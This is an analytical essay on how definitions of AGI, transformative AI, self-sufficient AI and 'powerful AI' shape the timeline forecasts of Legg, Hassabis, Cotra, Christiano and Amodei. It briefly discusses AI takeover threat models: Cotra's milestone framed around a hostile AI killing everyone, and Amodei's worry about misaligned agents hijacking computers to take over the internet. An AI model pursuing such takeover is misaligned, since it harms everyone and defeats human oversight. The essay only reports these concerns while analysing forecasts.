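A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, so no definition based on generality counts it as AGI. An early chatbot such as the first ChatGPT could attempt many kinds of task, including a poem, a legal letter or a computer program, but often did them badly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place the systems of around 2024 only at "Emerging AGI" on the 2023 scale. Someone using this scale could honestly have said at the time that AGI had arrived, at its lowest level, or that it hadn't, because no general system had yet reached the "Competent" level.

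Researchers have since changed how they measure breadth and level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to classifying systems as either narrow or general, arguing that breadth is a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes their alternative, which has five degrees of generality based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

Google DeepMind has changed the group of people it compares AI with, which was skilled adults in its 2023 scale. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose authors again include Legg and Morris, divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes testing AI on each faculty and comparing its scores with those of a representative sample of adults who have at least the equivalent of a high-school education. This standard is much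 lower for specialized abilities such as translation, because the median adult can't translate between most pairs of languages, while the median professional translator does it very well. The breadth requirement became stricter, from most tasks to all ten faculties, since Burnell and colleagues hold that a system lagging in any of them can't match human generality. Forecasts made since March 2026 that use "Google DeepMind's definition" of AGI may therefore refer to a different event than earlier ones.

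If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median in all of them. They are related in people, so the true share is higher, but it must be well below half. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes another standard, a well-educated adult, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used in 2025.

Graded levels make it harder to move the threshold for AGI unnoticed. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, points out that no fixed procedure governs changes to the 2023 levels or their benchmarks, and that both remain tied to Google DeepMind. Burnell and colleagues want outsiders to check the tasks and results, which would make the scores more trustworthy but still leave the company free to revise the framework.

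### Legg's minimal and full AGI

Legg described his own scale in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, a Google DeepMind podcast episode released on December 11, 2025. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. He chose this standard because an AI below it would fail at things we expect of people, while many people would not meet a much higher standard. "Full AGI" covers everything human minds can achieve, including new theories in physics and great symphonies. Superintelligence goes far beyond that, though Legg said every definition he had tried had significant problems.

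Legg put minimal AGI at 50% by 2028 and expected full AGI "three, four, five, six years later", which would be 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI came in 2028. He held both views on the same day, but someone who heard "AGI by 2028" in one report and "AGI in the early 2030s" in another might think he had become more pessimistic, when only the definition differed. When the host, Hannah Fry, asked about his 50-50 forecast for "AGI by 2028", Legg added that he meant minimal AGI.

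Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. First, the AI takes a large set of tests, perhaps thousands, on which researchers know how well people typically do. If it fails any of them, it isn't AGI. If it passes them all, a team gets a month or two to find a cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI can't. The team may look inside the system. If they can't find such a task, Legg would accept that, for most practical purposes, AGI had arrived.

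A hypothetical model from late 2026 might prove theorems no mathematician had proved but lose money running a small shop. It would be AGI if breadth alone were enough, and it could also be Competent on the 2023 scale, which requires most tasks, not all. Under Legg's stricter rule, the losses alone wouldn't disqualify it, because most people have never run a shop and many who try lose money. But if it lost money because it forgot what it had agreed with a supplier last week, or kept giving discounts to anyone who asked, it would have failed at something people can typically do, and its mathematics couldn't make up for that. Legg said in the podcast that AI was still poor at learning new skills over a long period, as people do in a new job, and that weakness would matter here.

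Legg's "minimal" AGI is a demanding standard. If the tests included 1,000 tasks, each of which 95% of people can do, the average person would fail 50 of them, but an AI would have to pass them all. Legg didn't specify what share of people must be able to do something before it counts as typical. If the share were 60% instead of 95%, the tests would include harder tasks, and an AI would probably pass them later.

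### Whether Legg's 2028 still refers to the same event

Legg used almost the same definition in 2023. He told Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* that a machine would count as AGI if its cognitive abilities covered what "people can typically do, possibly more". He also described the same kind of test, a broad set of tasks followed by a deliberate search for failures, and gave the same 50% chance by 2028. The event he was forecasting therefore stayed the same from 2023 to 2025, although its name changed from "AGI" to "minimal AGI".

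Legg's account of AGI's consequences did change. In 2023 he said human-level AI would transform the economy, because machines could then do the cognitive tasks that people do in it. By 2025 he was saying that minimal AGI wouldn't necessarily revolutionize the world, since the typical person isn't a Mozart or an Einstein. He may have changed his mind about what AGI will do, but that doesn't affect his forecast date, because his definition of AGI doesn't include economic effects.

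It is harder to tell whether Legg meant the same event before 2023. On the podcast, he traced his 50-50 forecast to his blog in 2009. In that post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he forecast "roughly human level AGI" without specifying which people or tasks he meant. His date had been 2025 for ten years. He kept that as the most likely year but gave 2028 as his mean, with a 90% chance that AGI would come between 2018 and 2036. He said the change came from quantifying his beliefs more carefully, not from greater pessimism. The probability he gave to the 2030s pulled the average up.

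A 50% chance by 2028 means a median of 2028, which can differ from a mean of 2028. In a 2011 post that Patel read out to him, Legg repeated the two dates and specified a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Its median is the cube root of the product of the mode and the squared mean. Counting from 2011, the mode is 14 years and the mean is 17, so the median is about 16 years, or 2027. Legg's later forecast of 50% by 2028 is thus about a year later than his 2011 forecast.

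Even so, Legg had probably come to expect faster progress. His 2011 forecast gave AGI a roughly 40% chance of arriving by December 2025. Since it had not arrived, ruling out those years and leaving the rest of the distribution unchanged would move the median to about 2030. Legg stayed at 2028, about two years earlier. This comparison assumes that "human level" in 2011 meant what "minimal AGI" meant in 2025. If the earlier standard was higher, the change in definition would explain some of the two-year difference.

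### Hassabis's definition and dates

Hassabis sets a much higher standard. In a January 2026 interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he said that AGI must have all human cognitive capabilities, "and I mean all". It would have to develop a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, and create a new genre of art instead of imitating existing ones. He also required physical intelligence, giving elite athletes as an example.

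Apart from the physical requirement, this is close to Legg's full AGI. Hassabis expected it in five to ten years, or 2031 to 2036, while Legg's estimate a month earlier implied 2031 to 2034. The two founders therefore roughly agreed on when the more demanding milestone would be reached, even though their headline dates for "AGI" were years apart.

Hassabis's forecasts have since moved quickly:

| When he spoke | What he forecast | Years implied |
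|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | AGI in three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| January 2026 | AGI in five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| April 2026 | AGI very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| June 2026 | AGI in three to five years, give or take one | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | Late 2028–late 2029 |

The April and June forecasts come from 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), which reports on Hassabis's October interview with *The Wall Street Journal*. Kanchwala warns in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that news outlets disagree about Hassabis's earlier figures.

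The change from June to October looks like a real revision. Hassabis told the *Journal*, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." After allowing for the four months that had passed, he brought the near end of his June window forward by about eight months and the far end by about twenty. 澎湃新闻 links the change partly to his drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, but its evidence is mainly a funding round, a planned clinical trial and better predictions of how drugs bind to proteins. Progress in drug discovery alone is weak evidence about AGI, which would have to work in every field.

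The longer forecast of January 2026 is more puzzling. In early 2025 Hassabis had described AGI in terms of cognitive tasks. A year later he added physical intelligence and said that robotics was still far from human ability. The October reports again describe only cognitive abilities. If physical skill explains the later dates in January, his forecast for a purely cognitive AGI may have changed little between early 2025 and October 2026. If his definition was the same throughout, he pushed his forecast back by several years and then reversed most of that change within nine months. Hassabis hasn't given separate dates for AGI with and without physical intelligence, so the public record doesn't show which happened.

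Hassabis doesn't seem to have added the requirement of scientific invention recently. In the early 2025 interview, he said it had always been his benchmark for AGI, and asked whether AI could have invented the game of Go, or relativity from what Einstein knew. He said this months before Altman suggested that AGI had "whooshed by", so the requirement wasn't a response to Altman. But "always" is his own recollection. In May 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted him as expecting "very capable, very general systems in the next few years". That forecast mentioned neither invention nor AGI, so it can't show that he added the requirement later.

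The requirement has become more specific. Kanchwala describes Hassabis's "Einstein Test" as training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. 量子位's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026) describes a version it dates to February 2026, in which the system has only knowledge from before 1901 and must produce Einstein's results of 1905, including special relativity. An AI could pass one version and fail the other. A system with the 1911 cutoff would start with some of the groundwork for general relativity, which Einstein had already published by then.

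量子位 presents the test as the way for AI to qualify as "general". However, the test measures very high ability in physics and almost no breadth. The theorem-proving model with the failing shop might pass it. The test also requires training a new system on old texts, which are scarce compared with modern data, so a system might fail only because it had too little training data.

Google DeepMind's own framework wouldn't settle whether an AI had met Hassabis's standard. Burnell and colleagues leave creativity out of the framework's ten faculties because it may be hard to isolate and measure objectively, though they test related abilities such as cognitive flexibility and problem solving. An AI could reach the 99th percentile in all ten without producing an original theory, because hardly anyone in a sample of ordinary adults has produced one. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical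 sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability and that such a result would need further scrutiny.

### AGI as something already here, or as superintelligence

Agüera y Arcas considers breadth sufficient for AGI and dates it to the first large language models. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced its arrival in a 2023 essay. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that he thinks language made the difference because a model has to learn grammar and a great deal about the world to predict the next word of any text. People can lose their language through brain damage and still do mathematics or compose music, but language models have no clear separation between language and reasoning. Users can therefore ask them for an open-ended range of things, and the models can use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

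This is a good argument that language models are broad, but it doesn't show that they are good at what they attempt. Morris and colleagues also treated chatbots as general in 2023, but gave them the lowest grade of AGI. Legg agreed in 2025 that AI showed "a lot more than sparks" of AGI, but said it still failed at too many ordinary tasks. Someone who adopts Agüera y Arcas's definition moves their date for AGI from the future to the past without changing their forecast of what AI will be able to do in 2030.

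The term's history doesn't show which side is using it correctly. Legg suggested the name to Ben Goertzel around 2001 for a field of research, so he saw no need for a threshold. The definition in Goertzel's resulting book, quoted by Burnell and colleagues, required AI to solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones but didn't compare AI with people. Mark Gubrud, who had used the term independently in 1997, required AGI to "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed".

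The standard for AGI has also risen. Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people now use AGI to mean superintelligence, or ask whether AI is conscious or has a soul. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists one definition of AGI as AI that performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Kantrowitz similarly objected to Hassabis that an AI able to do everything on his list would count as superintelligence. Hassabis replied that individual humans have produced new theories, so an AI that does this is still at human level. Superintelligence, he said, would do things no human brain can, such as thinking in 14 dimensions.

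Hassabis is right about each ability separately, but no person has had all of them. An AI that could match Einstein in physics, Picasso in painting and an elite athlete in sport would have a wider range of top abilities than anyone in history. It still wouldn't be superintelligent in the usual sense, but it would be far above Legg's minimal AGI. By Legg's estimate, raising the standard from minimal to full AGI makes the date three to six years later. By Agüera y Arcas's definition, AGI has existed for at least three years.

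## Cotra, Christiano and AI defined by its effect on the world

An AI could fail Legg's test for minimal AGI, because it can't do something most people can, and still change the world as much as the steam engine did. Forecasters mainly interested in such changes often define AI milestones by their consequences rather than by comparison with the human mind. Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, who both study the risks of advanced AI, have given dates or probabilities for several such milestones. These differ so much that anyone who reads Cotra's dates as a single series will miss much of her change of mind.

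### Transformative AI

In 2020 Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to reduce the risks of what it called transformative AI. In the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined the term as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or agricultural revolution. She made this measurable by specifying economic growth ten times faster than today's. The world economy would double every two and a half years instead of about every 25, and annual growth would rise from just under 3% to about 32%.

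This definition avoids arguments about which human abilities an AI must have. A system with a poor memory and no sense of touch would qualify if it sped up growth enough. Lifland used the same event for his early forecasts. In a January 2026 post, Cotra gave another reason for describing consequences. She said people interpret phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" very differently. She thinks the most reliable way to convey an extreme capability is to illustrate the consequences that made it worth forecasting.

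### AI that could transform the world and AI that has

"Transformative AI by 2040" could mean that by 2040 there is a system that could increase economic growth tenfold if widely used, or that growth has already increased tenfold. Cotra's 2020 forecast was closer to the first meaning. She estimated when a company could afford to train such a system, which would be before anyone had trained one and well before statisticians recorded growth of 32% a year.

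The time between the two dates depends on how quickly people adopt AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls this delay the "diffusion gap". He expects it to be longer than the step from AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields. His median for that step is four years, which implies a median of more than four years for the diffusion gap. Cotra doubts that adoption within the AI industry will lag behind ability by more than a couple of years, because AI companies face little regulation and are already automating as much of their own research as they can. Both could be right, since Cotra is considering one industry that is unusually eager to adopt AI, while Alexander is considering the whole economy, as the 2021 definition of transformative AI does.

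Judging by recent sales, AI adoption is fast but still far from transformative. Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May 2026 and that Anthropic and OpenAI together were on course for more than $200 billion by the end of the year. That is less than 0.2% of world output, which exceeds $100 trillion. Growth of 32% would add over $30 trillion to world output in a year.

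An effect on growth would be easy to recognize, but it would show up later than an AI's abilities, and people can argue about whether a given ability is enough to produce that effect. Wiblin cites a rule of thumb from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. Among tasks of the length that a model completes half the time, there are about a third that it always completes, another third that it sometimes completes and a final third that it never completes. Whether such a model "could" transform an economy depends on how much the tasks it never completes matter, and nobody can be sure of that until companies try to work without people.

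Governments can also widen the gap between when AI is able to transform the economy and when it does. A ban on AI managers, for example, would delay the effect on growth much more than it would delay the ability. A reader of Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) pointed out that AI would probably have to take over much of management to transform the economy, and that voters and officials might not allow it. The reader argued that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, forecasts that ignored it would look bad in hindsight.

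### Cotra's lower bar in 2022

In her 2020 report, Cotra put the median for transformative AI at about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036. Her 2022 update put the chance at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. She listed seven reasons for the earlier dates, "roughly in order of importance". The first was that she now pictured "a more specific and somewhat lower bar" for transformative AI.

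In 2020 Cotra imagined a system that could do almost all the tasks of remote workers, especially in scientific research. Such systems would do the work of a vast number of extra scientists and so speed up technology in general. By 2022 she thought it would be enough for AI to automate most of the work in machine-learning research and engineering, provided this made AI progress many times faster. The resulting AI would then automate the rest of science. A system that automates one field should be smaller and cheaper to train than one that automates them all.

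In a deliberately simple example, Cotra supposed that human researchers would need ten years, starting in some year T, to build an AI scientist. If they had AI developers that made their field progress ten times faster, they would need only one year.

Extending her example shows why the lower bar's contribution has no single value. Suppose she had always expected AI developers in year T but had at first overlooked how much they would speed up research. She would first have forecast an AI scientist in T + 10, and later AI developers in T. On her later beliefs, the two events are one year apart, so the change of definition accounts for one of the ten years and the change of belief for nine. On her earlier beliefs, they were ten years apart, so the change of definition accounts for all ten.

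Cotra also may not have changed her definition at all. If she was forecasting growth ten times faster than today's, as the official definition of transformative AI suggests, the event stayed the same and she revised her beliefs about it, concluding that a less capable system could cause it. If she was forecasting the arrival of the system she had in mind, as her phrase "lower bar" suggests, she replaced a harder event with an easier one.

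Cotra didn't say in her 2022 post how many years the lower bar contributed, and several of her other reasons for shortening her timeline depend on it. Her second reason was that transformative AI might not need to learn new skills efficiently, an ability she thought would be expensive to train. She had changed her mind about needing it mainly because AI could speed up AI research without it. Her third reason was that she gave more weight to the possibility that a scaled-up language model would be enough, and she wrote that the lower bar had made this seem more relevant. Other reasons would have shortened her timeline under either bar. For example, a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed, and AI had improved on some benchmarks faster than forecasters predicted.

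If the seven contributions simply added up, the largest would account for at least a seventh of the ten-year change, or about a year and a half. Its true share could be much larger, because the first three reasons overlap. To measure it, Cotra would have had to rerun her 2022 forecast with the old bar and everything else updated, and she published no such figure.

Another reader questioned whether the new bar was low enough to make much difference. Cotra's argument assumes that human labor is the main limit on AI research. The reader thought that computing power was often the limit, and noted that the most surprising benchmark results had come from fairly simple methods and enormous amounts of computation. If computing power is the limit, AI could do most of the researchers' tasks without speeding up progress many times over. Such a system wouldn't meet Cotra's lower bar, which also requires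 that acceleration, so the bar would be closer to the old one than it looks.

Some of the ten-year shift may also be noise. Cotra wrote that in 2020 she would have given meaningfully different numbers on different days. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten quotes her as saying that the 2022 changes came largely from thinking and talking with people, not from events in the world. The commenter finds it suspicious that the changes followed the mood around her. Cotra had raised this possibility herself, noting that most of her friends expected AI soon. But she wrote that she also had a reason to change her forecast too little, since a large change would make her earlier work look less reasonable.

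### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Cotra proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone that she hoped would be harder to argue about. She defined it as a population of AI systems, with the machines that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She proposed it after the policy writer Dean Ball said that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI. Cotra disagreed with Ball, partly because the model couldn't run a vending machine at a profit, but she didn't think the dispute was very interesting.

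To survive, these systems would have to use robots to maintain their power stations and data centers. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build more power stations. They would eventually need new science to replace materials that ran out. Cotra chose the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and a hostile AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself.

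Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. If AI could run every power station but people still ran them, the AI population might not survive if those people died. Cotra regards this dependence on deployment as an advantage, because she expects companies to automate each step soon after AI can do it, and anyone who doesn't expect that disagrees with her about something important in the future. She thought a self-sufficient AI population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten, or by early 2036.

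| When Cotra gave the date | Event | Even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI that can do almost all remote work, especially research | About 2050 |
| 2022 | AI that automates most AI research and makes it many times faster | About 2040 |
| January 2026 | AI that could survive and multiply without people | By early 2036 |

The event Cotra forecast in 2026 is much harder than the one she forecast in 2022, which requires no robots, mines or chip factories. A reader who treats all three dates as dates for "AGI" would miss this difference and conclude that her forecast had moved four years earlier, or slightly more, between 2022 and 2026.

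In a later 2026 post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave enough detail for a fairer comparison. She describes three stages of automation for any industry. At "adequacy", machines can just about keep producing without people. At "parity", removing the machines would slow progress more than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed progress up. She expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity about two years after that and supremacy within another year. Adequacy in producing AI, including the chips, factories and power stations, is roughly the same as self-sufficiency, and she expected it later still.

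Parity in AI research is the closest of these to the lower bar of 2022, because Cotra expects it to accelerate AI progress massively. Her rough intervals put it at around 2030, so her like-for-like forecast moved about ten years earlier, from 2040. If 2036 is taken as her median for self-sufficient AI, the harder definition gives a date six years later, and the headline forecast moves only four years, from 2040 to 2036. Cotra warns in the same post that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the median wait.

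Other writers have produced a false revision in the opposite direction. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, calls Cotra's 2020 forecast an "AGI timeline" centered on the 2050s. In a comment below it, a reader cites her recent statement to *The New York Times* that AGI was very likely within ten years, and guesses that she meant 2033 to 2035. Together, the two dates suggest a shift of almost two decades. Some of that shift is real, but the first date was for transformative AI, and the second is the reader's guess about when she expects AGI, a term Cotra says she tries to avoid.

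### Lee's fifty years

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debated when AI will become self-sufficient. Lee's median was 50 years, with less than a 10% chance of it happening within 20 years and a 10% or 20% chance of it never happening. Both were forecasting the same event, so the gap of about 40 years is a real disagreement, mostly about the physical world. According to Cotra, Lee had said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years.

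Lee's view comes largely from watching robots spread more slowly than he expected. Six years earlier he had seen delivery robots working well on a university campus and had written that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Humanoid robots would need better hands and would have to be cheap, durable and easy to repair. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to the 100 million or a billion robots he thinks necessary.

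Cotra replied that manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and that these are not very useful mainly because they have bad "brains". If so, better AI could make use of existing bodies. She asked whether Lee would extrapolate if production of good robots doubled every year. Starting from 10,000 a year, such growth would produce about five million robots in nine years but take more than 13 years to reach 100 million. Cotra's ten-year forecast is therefore easier to defend if a few million robots are enough, provided they last. Lee's main worry about extrapolating was that a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week adds little to the total.

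Lee also doubted that AI would have the knowledge it needed. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he said, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. Cotra replied that companies would profit from training AI on that knowledge, since chip factories can't keep up with demand, and that more capable AI might work out the rest by trial and error.

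Lee's most serious objection to the definition is about the last few tasks. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialized robots and hire a person for the rest, such as a worker at a particular mine in Chile. He thought tens of millions of people worldwide might still be needed for such work. A company that has automated 99% of a mine may have little reason to replace the last workers, so AI could go years without becoming self-sufficient even after it was able to do their work. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these scattered tasks, much as chatbots learned many kinds of writing at once. She also thinks superintelligent systems might skip ordinary robots and invent tiny self-replicating machines. Lee accepted that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way, but thought a new kind of technology could take decades.

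Changing the definition would also make Lee's date much earlier. He thought AI might be able to run a society by instructing willing human workers through earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. Cotra expects some weaker milestone of this kind, such as the number of people an AI population still needs, to be more useful to policymakers. She guesses that this number is tens of millions today.

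### Christiano's singularity and Dyson sphere

Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, was among the people Cotra thanked for discussing her lower bar, but he has published probabilities for much more extreme events. In 2022 he put about 15% on a "singularity" by 2030 and about 40% by 2040. He meant something like an economy that doubles every one or two years, which is faster growth than Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires. His 40% by 2040 doesn't necessarily mean he was more cautious than Cotra, who gave 50% at the time, because she was forecasting an event that should come first.

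Christiano had also written that transformative AI was more likely to be years than decades away, with a real chance of months. A reader couldn't reconcile this with a 40% chance by 2040. Christiano explained that he was measuring from when AI has a large impact, for instance by adding 10% to economic output, to when it has a transformative one. The two statements were consistent because the shorter period didn't start from the present, as the reader had assumed.

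Christiano gave the same percentages again in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, this time for AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures its energy. According to the prediction-market page *When we will have an AI capable of building a Dyson Sphere?*, he gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. This forecast concerns what an AI could do, while his 2022 forecast of a singularity concerned an effect on the economy. An economy could double every year for several years and still be far from able to enclose the sun, and an AI could know how to build the sphere before growth had sped up much. Christiano may have given the same numbers for both because he saw them as parts of the same transformation.

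Whether that is reasonable depends on how quickly extreme technology follows from automated research. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Cotra as expecting near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AI agents starts inventing. On that view, the dates for automated research and for a Dyson sphere could be only a few years apart. Epoch AI thinks futurists should examine this step more closely. If Lee is right about physical bottlenecks, the step could take decades, and the choice between the two events would affect the forecast more than almost anything else.

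Christiano has also used a third event. In a comment on an essay that estimated the odds of AGI, he wrote that he doesn't often think about AGI timelines, especially for a definition as extreme as the essay's. He prefers to think about transformative AI, or about AI "as economically impactful as a simulated human" at a given price. The price matters because few companies would hire a simulated human for a million dollars an hour. This event requires neither a singularity nor a Dyson sphere, and he didn't give a date for it.

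Christiano's three events could happen years apart. Only his 2022 forecast and his Dyson-sphere forecast attach probabilities to years, and the two agree exactly. At most, they show that his forecast was stable for two events he may have regarded as nearly the same.

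## Amodei, Anthropic and "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives dates for what he calls "powerful AI". Like Legg and Hassabis, he defines his milestone by what an AI can do, not by its effect on the world. He has used the same definition since October 2024, so his dates should be easier to compare than Altman's or Cotra's. But he and his company have made the same dates sound more likely in some places than in others.

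### A country of geniuses

Amodei introduced the definition in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He called AGI "an imprecise term that has gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype" (quoted in *Comments on "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei*) and preferred "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering". He repeated the definition in full in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026.

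Amodei's definition requires powerful AI to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He lists biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing, and gives the examples of proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and writing difficult software from scratch. Programming and mathematics have no Nobel Prize, so in those fields the comparison must be with people of similar standing.

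Powerful AI must also have all the tools of a person who works remotely, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can use them to order materials, direct experiments or give people instructions, all more skillfully than the most capable people in the world. This skill requirement is stricter than the better-known comparison with Nobel winners, which applies only to most fields.

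Powerful AI can work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks, asking questions when necessary, as a good employee would. It doesn't need a body, so it could lack the physical skills that Hassabis requires for AGI, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

The other properties concern scale. The computers that trained the model can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed except when it has to wait for slower software or the physical world. The copies can work separately or together. A million of them could do the work of 10 million to 100 million people. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in the 2026 essay he asks readers to imagine 50 million of them. An AI smarter than any Nobel winner would not qualify as "powerful AI" if it were too expensive for a company to run more than a few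 copies.

Amodei's "powerful AI" is well above Legg's minimal AGI. Arena Magazine observed that others might call it AGI or even artificial superintelligence, and Glenn Lockwood calls it superintelligence on his website. He lists Amodei as expecting superintelligence "as early as 2026", next to Hassabis's forecast that AGI would start to emerge between 2030 and 2035. Readers could conclude that Amodei expected superintelligence years before Hassabis expected AGI, but Amodei had said only that powerful AI could come that early.

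Giving a single date for powerful AI makes sense if its properties arrive together, and Amodei thinks they roughly will. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in late 2024 (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), he extrapolated from models at the level of a high-school student, then an undergraduate, then a PhD. Toner thinks this kind of progression misled people about AGI. In a footnote to the 2026 essay, Amodei accepts that AI's strengths and weaknesses differ from people's but argues that it is advancing "fairly uniformly along every dimension", so the unevenness may not matter in the end. If he is wrong, the date for powerful AI depends on whichever property arrives last.

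### What Amodei and Anthropic forecast

In August 2023 Patel asked Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast when AI would reach something like human level. Amodei replied that it depended on the threshold. A model that seemed like a generally well-educated person, even after an hour's conversation, could come in two or three years unless companies or governments slowed development for safety reasons. But such a model might not be able to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy. To speed up AI research, he said, a model would have to help the thousand people who are best at it, and one slightly better than the average person at everything might not help them much. Companies also take time to fit a new tool into their work. He suspected that AI would pass all these thresholds within a few years.

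His later forecasts are for powerful AI, a much harder event:

| When | Event | Wording | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | AI that seems well educated for an hour | "could happen in two or three years" | August 2025–August 2026 |
| October 2024 | Powerful AI | "could come as early as 2026" | 2026 at the earliest |
| March 2025, submission | Powerful AI | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Late 2026 at the earliest |
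| March 2025, announcement | Powerful AI | "we expect" | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| January 2026 | Powerful AI | "could be as little as 1–2 years away" | 2027 at the earliest |
| June 2026 | Powerful AI | "likely" if scaling continues "a year or two longer" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

Amodei's forecasts of "human level in two or three years" in 2023 and "1–2 years" in 2026 refer to different thresholds, though together they can give the impression that he always puts AGI about two years away. The first was for an AI that could converse competently for an hour, and the second was for a far more capable "country of geniuses". He had said in 2023 that the harder thresholds could come later.

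The two entries for March 2025 concern the same document. In its submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Anthropic (2025) used "could". In the announcement on its website, Anthropic used "we expect" and attributed this to Amodei's essay, although he had written there that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. The "we expect" sentence was still on the website in late November 2026. The submission also forecast, without hedging, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

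Both documents set a slightly lower bar than Amodei's essay. The essay required AI to be smarter than Nobel winners, while the documents required it to match or exceed them. Their lists of properties also left out the speed and the millions of copies, although the submission kept the phrase about a country of geniuses.

In January 2026 Amodei went back to his original definition. He saw a "decent chance" of powerful AI in one to two years and a "very strong chance" of it in the next few. He specified in a footnote that he meant the technical ability, and that many of the social consequences could take a few years longer. He could therefore expect AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years and also think that AI more capable than everyone might be only one or two years away.

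News reports differed over how sure he was. Fortune (2026) kept his hedge and wrote that powerful AI "may" materialize that soon. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a "strong belief" that within a year or two "we will face" a country of geniuses. Anyone who compared the Axios version with a later statement that used "could" would wrongly conclude that Amodei had become less sure.

He has since come to think that AI is moving faster, but he has not given an earlier date. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential*, from early 2026, he said that progress had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two, and that a country of geniuses was a few years away. His conditional forecast followed in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. By September he was telling an interviewer that he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress, according to a video title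 in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*.

That month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, and he wanted "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. Neither period is a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive, because agents could hijack computers without being good at biology, and the extra year or two is the time he hoped a slowdown would gain.

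The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared in November and concerns legislation and Anthropic's voluntary measures. In it, Amodei writes that AI is surpassing people "in domain after domain". Mowshowitz's section-by-section commentary, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), has no heading about timelines.

Amodei's standard for "powerful AI" therefore did not change, apart from Anthropic's less demanding version in March 2025. His earliest date moved later by between one and twelve months. "As early as 2026" could mean any month of that year, and one year after the January 2026 essay is January 2027. The later end of his range hardly changed, since "the next few" years from January 2026 end at about the same time as the present administration.

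Amodei wrote "could" in 2024, and Anthropic wrote both "expect" and "could" in the same month of 2025, so his stated confidence did not fall from "expect" to "could" either. The exception was "expect", which came from an announcement that overstated the essay it cited. None of these documents gives a median forecast, so they can't show exactly how far Amodei's own belief moved.

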